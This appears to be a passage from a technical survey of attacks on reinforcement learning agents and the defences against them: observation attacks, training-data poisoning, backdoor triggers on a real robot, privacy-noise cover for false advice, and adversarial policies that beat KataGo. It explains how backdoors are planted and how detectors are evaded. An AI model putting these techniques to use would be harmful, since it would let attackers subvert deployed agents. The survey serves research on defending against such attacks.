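An agent that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to handle earlier ones. Continuing to train against the earlier attackers as well discourages this. Liang and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium in finite-length games with a fixed number of discrete actions, because each round must add a new policy and there are only finitely many. The proof doesn't apply directly to their experiments, which use continuous actions.

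They tested GRAD on five simulated robots and trained new attackers against each finished agent. Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's average score was 45% higher than that of the strongest rival. A further test applied the coupling limit to the mean of the last ten perturbations:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
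| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

PA-ATLA-PPO trains in alternation with PA-AD. GRAD's lead over the better rival ranges from 5% in HalfCheetah, which is less than one standard deviation, to 36% in Humanoid. Part of this lead may come from training, because GRAD, unlike the two rivals in this table, trained against temporally coupled attackers. It also trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for the ATLA agents.

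GRAD takes 20 to 40 hours on one graphics card even for these tasks, and Liang and colleagues leave images to future work. Sun and colleagues tested DP-DQN in Freeway against PA-AD at 15/255. It scored 28.5 under the temporally coupled version of the attack and 29.0 under the ordinary one, a difference well within the noise over ten runs. It is again unclear whether these attacks take the purifier into account.

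### What a certificate covers

A valid certificate for a norm ball covers every coupled attack inside that ball. SA-DQN's certificates in Pong, for example, hold regardless of what the attacker showed the agent one step earlier. Empirical defences have no such guarantee, and WocaR's robots withstood the usual attacks but fell over under a coupled one.

An illusory attack can move observations outside the norm ball. Enlarging the ball would not solve this, just as it did not for the erased pedestrian. A policy certified against the mirrored start would have to push the cart the same way whether the pole leaned left or right.

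Using the observation history doesn't solve the problem either. BP-DQN, the version of Sun and Zheng's defence that tracks possible true states, rules out states that the agent could not have reached. But an illusory sequence is a possible history, so BP-DQN can end up tracking the imaginary pole instead of the real one.

### Readings the attacker cannot alter

The attack is undetectable only while the attacker controls every observation. As with SHIFT-I, a single true reading exposes the false sequence if it comes before the damage is done. In CartPole, the perfect attack ended the game after about 30 steps on average, so a true reading every ten steps would usually come in time, but one every hundred steps would not. An attacker who knew the schedule would have to make the false sequence match the true state again before each reading, which rules out most long deceptions.

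True readings are even more useful against coupled attacks, because each one reveals the current perturbation. If the perturbation can change by at most ε/5 per step, the agent knows the next perturbation to within ε/5. A pessimistic agent could then consider a much smaller set of candidate states. This works only if the coupling limit holds, as it might for a drifting sensor. An attacker who controls the data feed could change the perturbation faster.

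A second, trusted sensor can run all the time, even if it is less accurate. Suppose it measures position to within a distance r, and the agent rejects any main reading further than r from its measurement. Any false reading that passes is then at most 2r from the true position. This check limits an attack of any size to a budget of 2r, so a certificate for that budget would cover any reading that passes. With a sensor accurate to 2 metres, the certificate would have to hold for errors of up to 4 metres. Franzmeyer and colleagues also call for hardened observation channels and for defences at the hardware and system levels, because software cannot detect a perfect illusory attack from the observations alone.

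## Poisoned training data and backdoor triggers

A poisoning attack happens before the agent is deployed. The attacker changes what the agent learns from, such as the rewards in a set of recorded games. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as a sticker in the camera's view, makes it take an action the attacker chose.

DP-DQN, SA-DQN and smoothing assume that training has not been poisoned. DP-DQN learns from true rewards, and its diffusion model needs clean frames to train on. The certificates of SA-DQN and smoothing prove that an attack can't change the action the agent takes on the true frame. If poisoned training has taught the agent the wrong action for that frame, the certificates apply to that wrong action.

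Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the trained network. This helps against poisoning, which changes some of the records, but it does not stop observation attacks.

### How far r changed records can move the policy

Let D₀ be the clean dataset and D_r the same dataset after an attacker has changed r records. The datasets D₁, D₂ and so on lead from one to the other, one change at a time. If the training procedure M is (ε_p, δ)-differentially private, each change can alter the probability of any set Z of trained networks by at most a factor of exp(ε_p), plus δ. Applying this limit to the first two changes gives

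P(M(D₀) ∈ Z) ≤ exp(2ε_p) · P(M(D₂) ∈ Z) + (1 + exp(ε_p)) · δ

and after r changes

P(M(D₀) ∈ Z) ≤ exp(rε_p) · P(M(D_r) ∈ Z) + δ_r, where δ_r = δ · (exp(rε_p) − 1)/(exp(ε_p) − 1)

This property is called group privacy. To turn it into a statement about returns, suppose every return lies between 0 and b, and let J(D) be the average return of agents trained on D. As in PixelDP's proof, adding up the inequality over all thresholds gives the same limit for averages, so

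J(D_r) ≥ exp(−rε_p) · [J(D₀) − bδ_r]

For an agent that averages 20 points out of a possible 34, with ε_p = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the guaranteed average is 18.1 after 10 changed records, 12.1 after 50 and 2.7 after 200. It falls to half the original average at about 69 records, which is ln 2 divided by ε_p. The guarantee is useful only if the privacy is very strong. At ε_p = 10, the value in the study of expert demonstrations mentioned earlier, a single changed record would reduce the guaranteed average to 0.0009 points.

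J is also an average over the random noise in training, so one unlucky network can score below the bound.

### The multi-level certified defence

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses group privacy to protect agents that learn offline, from recorded games. It considers two kinds of attack. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes during data collection and may rewrite up to r whole games. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits up to r single steps after collection.

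Each threat set needs its own form of private training. For single steps, Liu and colleagues use DP-SGD's clipping and noise. For whole games, they train a separate copy of the network on each of several games, clip the total change to each copy's weights, average the changes and add noise to the average.

They also use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that adds up the privacy loss from many updates more tightly. Its bound on the return is

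J(D_r)/b ≥ exp(−ρ) · (J(D₀)/b)^(α/(α−1))

where α > 1 is the order of the variant and ρ is its limit on the privacy loss from r changes. The choice of variant matters a great deal. For a DQN in Freeway at the middle noise level, the ordinary definition certified the average action against 0.7 poisoned games, and the Rényi version certified it against 58.7.

The experiments used DQN and C51, a DQN variant that learns the whole distribution of returns, on Freeway and Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A third algorithm, IQL, controlled the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Each dataset had 2 million transitions, and the researchers trained 50 networks per setting.

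In Freeway, the average return was certified to fall by less than half with 70 of the 976 games (7.17%) poisoned. In Breakout, the same guarantee held with about 75 of the 3,648 games (2.05%) poisoned.

The Freeway result is weaker evidence than it looks. The DQN scored 20.1 without privacy and between 16.0 and 16.9 with it, while an agent that always walks forward scores about 21 in Sun and Zheng's set-up. If the set-ups are comparable, the certificate protects half the score of an agent that plays worse than this fixed policy, which can't be poisoned because it doesn't learn from data. The private DQN in Breakout gives better evidence, since it kept 366.6 of 385.4 points at the lowest noise level. At the highest level, it kept 268.4, and C51 fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

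Liu and colleagues also ran real attacks on a HalfCheetah agent that scored 87.0 with clean data. When they reversed the sign of the rewards in 10% of the games, the average return was 68.5, compared with a guarantee of 48.8. At 20%, the return was 61.0 and the guarantee 23.2. Random rewards did less damage. The gap between the returns and the guarantees may mean that the bound is loose or that a better attack exists. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained without privacy, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the defence.

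An attacker can also circumvent the headline percentage by spreading changes across many games. The transition-level certificates tolerate about ten times as many changes as the trajectory-level ones, so perhaps 700 steps in Freeway. Altering one step in each of the 976 games would exceed both limits while changing only 0.05% of the data.

Estimating the return adds some uncertainty. The researchers played ten games with each of the 50 networks and applied a formula that assumes all 500 games are independent samples. Games played with the same network share the same training noise, so the stated confidence of 99.9% is probably too high.

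A defender has only the suspect dataset, so they can't measure J(D₀). But they can measure the return of the agent they trained and use the inequality in the other direction to calculate how much better an agent trained on clean data could have been.

### COPA, which splits the data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier defence from the group behind CROP, needs no noise. It divides the recorded games into, say, 50 parts and trains a separate network on each. The trained networks vote on every action. A hash function computes a number from each game's contents, and that number decides which part the game goes into, so changing one game can't move any of the others to a different part.

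Adding or removing a game affects only one network, so K such changes can alter at most K votes. Each altered vote can move from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. The leading action therefore still wins if the margin is larger than 2K. With 35 votes against 15, the margin is 20, so the action still wins after any 9 changes. Replacing a game counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

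The proof holds with certainty, whereas the private method's certificates are statistical. However, a vote among 50 networks cannot certify an action against more than 25 changes, even if it is unanimous. Using more networks would raise this limit but leave each network less data to learn from.

The vote margin is sometimes narrow at the steps that matter most, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. Two versions of COPA therefore add up votes from several recent steps, on the assumption that the right action rarely changes from one frame to the next.

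Liu and colleagues compared the two methods, using the basic version of COPA. The last column gives the number of poisoned games that the average action can tolerate.

| Game | DQN training | Score with clean data | Poisoned games tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Private, noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Private, noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Private, noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
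| Breakout | Private, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Private, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Private, noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At similar scores, the private method tolerates almost six times as many poisoned games as COPA in Freeway, but only 15% more in Breakout. Liu and colleagues claim a fivefold improvement, but this refers to the most robust step of a game, where the Breakout figures are 99 for the private method and 25 for COPA. If they kept COPA's way of counting, COPA's figures cover only half as many replaced games, which would make the private method's lead larger.

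COPA's guarantee for the return is much more limited. Like CROP's absolute bound, it needs a deterministic environment and a short game. Liu and colleagues had to stop after 400 steps in Freeway, where COPA could certify at most 5 points, and after 75 steps in Breakout, where it could certify at most 2.

They also report that COPA guarantees half the return with at most 0.008% of the Freeway games poisoned, compared with 7.17% for their own method. The 0.008% can't refer to the same dataset of 976 games, because it would be less than a tenth of one game. It equals one game in 12,500, so it probably comes from a larger dataset. Counted in games, their method would tolerate about 70 times as much poisoning as COPA, not 900 times. COPA's guarantee also applies to one particular shortened game, while theirs applies to an average over full games.

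### Privacy noise as cover for false advice

Privacy noise can also make poisoning harder to detect. Hossain and La (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, studied agents that learn together by sending each other Q-values as advice. To keep its experience private, each agent adds random noise to the values before sending them. The receiving agent rejects advice that is too far from what it has seen before, but because every message contains noise, it has to accept larger deviations.

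If the receiver normally rejects values more than 1 away from the expected one, adding Laplace noise of scale 2 would put honest messages outside that limit 61% of the time. To cut false alarms to 5%, the receiver has to raise the limit to 6, which lets a dishonest agent shift its advice by up to 6 without triggering an alarm.

In Hossain and La's main test, ten agents searched a 10 × 10 grid for a goal, with ε_p = 1. After 5,000 episodes, they needed an average of 7.5 steps when all the agents were honest, 11.3 (51% more) when 20% were attackers and 12.4 (64% more) when 40% were.

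The experiment shows that false advice does harm, but it does not include the same attack in a system without privacy noise, so it cannot show how much of the harm the noise made possible. The listed alarm limits are 100 without noise and 100,000 with it, while the largest reward is 10 and all advice must stay within the range of the rewards. If the limits are in the same units as the rewards, the detector would never have raised an alarm, with or without noise. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, give the same warning about systems in which many participants train a shared model.

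Zhu and colleagues argued that differential privacy makes advice between agents more secure, and Liu and colleagues' certificates seem to support this. In the certified defence, the learner clips each game's influence and adds the noise, so an attacker can't avoid the privacy mechanism. In Hossain and La's system, however, each sender adds its own noise, and a dishonest sender can replace it with something harmful. A receiver could still look for a steady bias over many messages, because honest noise largely averages out.

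### A backdoor in a real robot

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, expect many users to download a policy from someone with more computing power instead of training their own. That person may have hidden a backdoor in it. In the paper's toy example, with γ = 0.99, the best policy earns a return of 99, but a single trigger makes the backdoored agent take an action that earns 1 point immediately and leads to a state where it never earns anything again.

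*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates by camera and LiDAR (a laser distance sensor). The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle. The attacker could influence what the camera saw but not the LiDAR readings, and used 5% of the training steps to plant the backdoor.

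Without the patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a cleanly trained one, a difference a user would hardly notice. With the patch in view, it did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of trials, while three older attacks succeeded in between 21.3% and 57.0%. Those figures are for robots trained with PPO. With TRPO, a related algorithm, the robot reached its goal in 90.7% of trials without the patch, and the attack worked in 76.3% with it. All the tests took place indoors with one type of robot and obstacles that didn't move.

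The patch is physically on the floor, so the camera image is accurate and a defence against false observations has nothing to correct. The LiDAR readings were also accurate, but they went into the same network as the image, and that network had been trained to act on the patch. A trusted sensor offers more protection if a separate system uses it, for example to stop the robot before a collision.

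Group privacy could in principle limit a backdoor planted through the data. The score with the patch in view is also computed from the trained network, so the bound applies to it. Apart from the small δ_r term, a poisoned agent would keep at least a fraction exp(−rε_p) of the score that a cleanly trained agent gets with the patch in view. But 5% of Liu and colleagues' 2 million transitions is 100,000, far more than their certificates cover. Huang and colleagues' procedure also adds the attacker's goal to the training objective, although the paper describes the attacker as changing only data. The procedure therefore fits someone who tampers with a dataset less well than it fits a dishonest supplier, who could leave out the privacy noise.

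### Would purification remove the trigger?

Apparently no published work tests DP-DQN, or any other diffusion purifier, against a backdoored agent. A purifier trained on clean frames might remove a strange patch, because its training frames contain none. But DP-DQN takes only a few reverse steps, which suit faint noise and may not remove a patch. A 16 × 16 patch that differs from the floor by 0.5 in brightness has an L2 norm of 8, compared with 4.94 for noise of 15/255 over the whole frame. A purifier trained on frames that contain the patch may learn to preserve it.

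The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Bharti and colleagues, who clean each observation with a simpler method:

1. Run the suspect policy for a while in an environment that the user knows to be free of triggers, and record the states.
2. Find the directions in which these states vary most. Together they form the "safe subspace".
3. Project every later observation onto the safe subspace, which removes any part that points in another direction, and give the result to the policy.

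If the trigger f is orthogonal to the safe subspace, then Proj(s + f) = Proj(s), and the policy never receives the trigger. The trigger's size doesn't matter if the user knows the subspace exactly. This threat set allows changes of any size but only in certain directions, whereas a norm ball allows small changes in any direction.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on backdoored agents in two Atari games and report that it performed well. In Boxing, the agent read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed an unused byte from 0 to 255. That byte is always 0 in clean play, so the projection removes the trigger easily. In Breakout, the trigger was a small square in the top left corner of the frame, and the projection removed it from the image. The Breakout result shows that cleaning can remove at least one visible trigger, though the method used a linear projection rather than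 a diffusion model.

They also proved a limit on the loss of return:

V* − V ≤ L/(1−γ)² · √(Σ_{i>d} λ_i) + η

Here V* is the best return without a trigger, and V is the cleaned policy's return when the attacker uses a trigger. The λ_i measure how much clean states vary in the directions that the projection removes, and L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change between states. The error η comes from estimating the subspace and shrinks as the user collects more clean data.

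The guarantee is too loose for most practical purposes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, but the first term multiplies the discarded variation by 10,000L. The amount of clean data needed grows with 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 million at this γ. The theorem also assumes that the action probabilities change smoothly, but a DQN switches abruptly between actions.

A more serious limit is that the defence assumes the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. An attacker could choose a trigger that occurs in normal play, such as an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects, and at least part of it would then lie inside that subspace. A diffusion purifier would also struggle with such a trigger, as it did with SHIFT's false frames.

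Using the agent's history may help with some of these triggers. *Recover Triggered States* trains a network to predict how the environment changes and uses it to replace a triggered state with a clean one. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) are more recent proposals for defending a backdoored agent while it runs.

Other backdoors are triggered by an opponent's behaviour rather than a mark in the image. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is a particular series of moves by the victim's opponent in a game. When the victim sees these moves, it tries to lose as quickly as possible. Every frame shows the game accurately, so even a perfect purifier would pass the trigger on to the agent.

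## Moved objects and hostile opponents, attacks through the environment

An attacker who can't tamper with an agent's training or sensors can still change its environment, for example by leaving a box in a robot's path or playing bizarre moves against a game program. The agent observes the new situation accurately but acts badly because its training didn't prepare it for anything similar.

A certificate for the norm ball doesn't help here. It guarantees that the agent acts on an altered observation as it would on the true state s. When the observation is accurate, this reduces to π(s) = π(s), which is true of any policy, even an untrained one, and doesn't show whether π(s) is a good action.

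### Onions and dishes on the counters

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies an attacker who rearranges objects before the agent starts. The attacker can't change the agent's own state, and the new arrangement must be one that could arise from the normal starting state. The budget limits the number of changes to the scene rather than the distance between images.

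Wang and Liu run their tests in Overcooked, a 2D cooking game in which one agent controls two cooks. The cooks put onions in a pot, dish up the soup and deliver it. The counters normally start empty. The attacker may make three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on a counter, or onions in an empty pot. Wang and Liu assume that these objects don't directly hinder the cooks, so a sensible cook could ignore a stray onion or use it.

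To choose the changes, the attacker records normal games and estimates how much each possible object would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions:

J(ŝ₀) = Σ_t ∂π(a*_t | s_t)/∂s_t · (s₀ − ŝ₀)

Here s₀ is the normal arrangement, ŝ₀ is the changed one, and a*_t is the agent's usual action at step t. The attacker scores each object separately and combines the highest-scoring ones, leaving out any that often appear in normal play.

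The estimate ignores chain reactions and treats adding a whole onion as a tiny change, so it can miss the most harmful arrangement. Wang and Liu consider an exhaustive search too slow, but it might be feasible for a final test. With 20 free counters, there are 9,120 ways to put an onion or a dish on each of three counters. Playing one game from each arrangement would take about nine times the 1,000 games they played per agent in each attack test.

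They trained agents by self-play and by fictitious co-play (FCP), in which the agent practises with a varied pool of partners. These are the average scores over the six kitchen layouts, calculated from their results for each layout:

| Agent | No attack | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| FCP, with extra training | 393 | 76 | 32 |
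| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting arrangements | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Self-play with BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| FCP with BAT | 454 | 293 | 194 |

The self-play agent loses 95% of its score under the attack, but it also loses 88% when the objects are placed at random. Most of the loss therefore occurs because the agent has trained only in a tidy kitchen.

RADIAL, the only norm-based defence in the comparison, keeps a larger share of its score under attack than the undefended agents. But its score without an attack is a third lower than the self-play agent's. It was trained for changes of up to 1/255, while adding an onion probably changes an entry in the agent's input from 0 to 1.

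### Boosted Adversarial Training

BAT (Boosted Adversarial Training) is Wang and Liu's own defence. The obvious approach would be to keep training the agent in attacked kitchens, but an agent that never delivers any soup there gets no reward to learn from. BAT therefore has two stages:

1. The agent learns by imitation to act in a changed kitchen roughly as it did in the normal one. The training targets are softened versions of its old action probabilities. For example, with two actions, a 90% preference becomes about 81%, which leaves the agent some freedom to respond to the new objects.
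2. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, in a mixture of normal and changed kitchens.

Under attack, the self-play agent with BAT scores nine times as much as the one with extra training alone. It also plays better in the normal kitchen, but it still loses 61% of its score under attack.

Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the agent's starts. Starting it in the same mixture of kitchens, without the imitation stage, raises the score under attack from 18 to 129. BAT adds another 35 points on average, but it does worse than varied starts alone in two of the six layouts and about the same in a third. Wang and Liu have not yet tested this in 3D or on a real robot.

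### Opponents that win by falling over

An opponent can keep changing the situation throughout the game. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to exploit one particular agent, the victim. As with observation attacks on a fixed agent, the attacker can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to search for the best attack. The attacker must be able to play against the victim but needs no access to its network or sensors.

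The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stops the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker never stands up, but it wins 86% of games because the runner falls over without being touched.

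To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues fixed its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. This "masked" runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games but did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78%. The runner had been losing to the adversary because it observed the adversary's position accurately, and replacing that observation with a false one protected it.

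In You Shall Not Pass, opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so the attacker had to find particular postures, not just behave in unfamiliar ways. The attack also depends on the game. In sumo, where a fallen player loses, Gleave and colleagues found that the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents.

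Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Runners trained only against the adversary lost the ability to play a normal blocker, but mixing in normal games mostly prevented this. New attackers trained against the improved runners still won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training may therefore have fixed the original confusion and left a more ordinary physical weakness.

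### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might have been harder to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

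The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass completely stopped this attack.

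A second attacker, trained against the version with this rule, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

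The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. Self-play probably missed the weakness because KataGo always faced an opponent that shared it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, but once the trick was known, a person could use it without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

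### Why purification has nothing to remove

A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, so there is no false observation to correct. The ring of stones is a valid state, since legal moves produced it. If a purifier leaves the position alone, KataGo makes the same mistake, and if it removes a stone, KataGo plans from a position that differs from the real board.

The same problem could make DP-DQN worse at handling moved objects. Its diffusion model learns from the games of a trained agent, which might never leave an onion on a certain counter. The purifier could treat a real onion there as an error and erase it. Erasing it might help if the onion doesn't matter, just as masking helped the runner. But if a robot's purifier erased an unexpected box, the robot would drive into the box.

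DP-DQN's maximin rule doesn't solve the problem either. It guards against uncertainty about the state, but KataGo receives the correct state and misestimates its value. Taking the minimum over several candidate states that all contain the ring would help only if the network's value estimate for at least one of them reflected the danger.

This failure is easier to fix than the one SHIFT causes, because KataGo already has all the information it needs. Better training or more search could in principle solve the problem, and more search does lower the attacker's win rate.

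### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

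| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks use a ring of stones, varying the size of the ring or the stones inside it. In the exception, which won 91% of games, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture its play depended on. People find the ring variations about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo against one does not reliably protect it against the next.

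The win rates don't show that the May 2024 version was weaker than its predecessor, because each version faced a different attacker. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project, reports a win rate of only 27% for the December attacker at 65,536 visits, and a better-trained one might have done as well as the May attacker.

The vision transformer result suggests that convolution is not the cause, though a different design may still help. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a purely convolutional one on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

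KataGo has since switched to transformers. Its training site announced the first official release that supports them in July 2026, and its self-play games began using them in late August. There appears to be no published attack on these networks. They are stronger than the older networks, but KataGo was already superhuman when the first attack beat it.

### Training against more kinds of attack

Training against known attacks has made new ones harder to find. One attacker trained from an early checkpoint won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program after nine rounds of this training, but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack, by contrast, had quickly extended to higher visit counts. Defending against any fixed attack also takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

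But an attacker needs only one weakness that the training missed. Training the attacker with the 81% win rate took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, and training against a whole population of opponents, as GRAD does for observation attacks. They also propose updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it, since all the attacks above were developed against a frozen copy.

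A similar pattern appears in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), where attackers and defenders repeatedly revised their methods on a simulated humanoid robot. The defences fixed particular failures, and later attacks worked around them, for instance by keeping a false reading below the defender's alarm threshold. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had stopped the undefended robot. These attacks falsify sensor readings or inject commands, so they don't test changes to the robot's surroundings.

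Go is also unusually favourable to the defender, because the rules are fixed, the attacker can make only legal moves, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues point out that in a cooperative setting such as driving, even the best policy may be exploitable. For example, anyone can hold up a car that always stops for pedestrians by standing in front of it.
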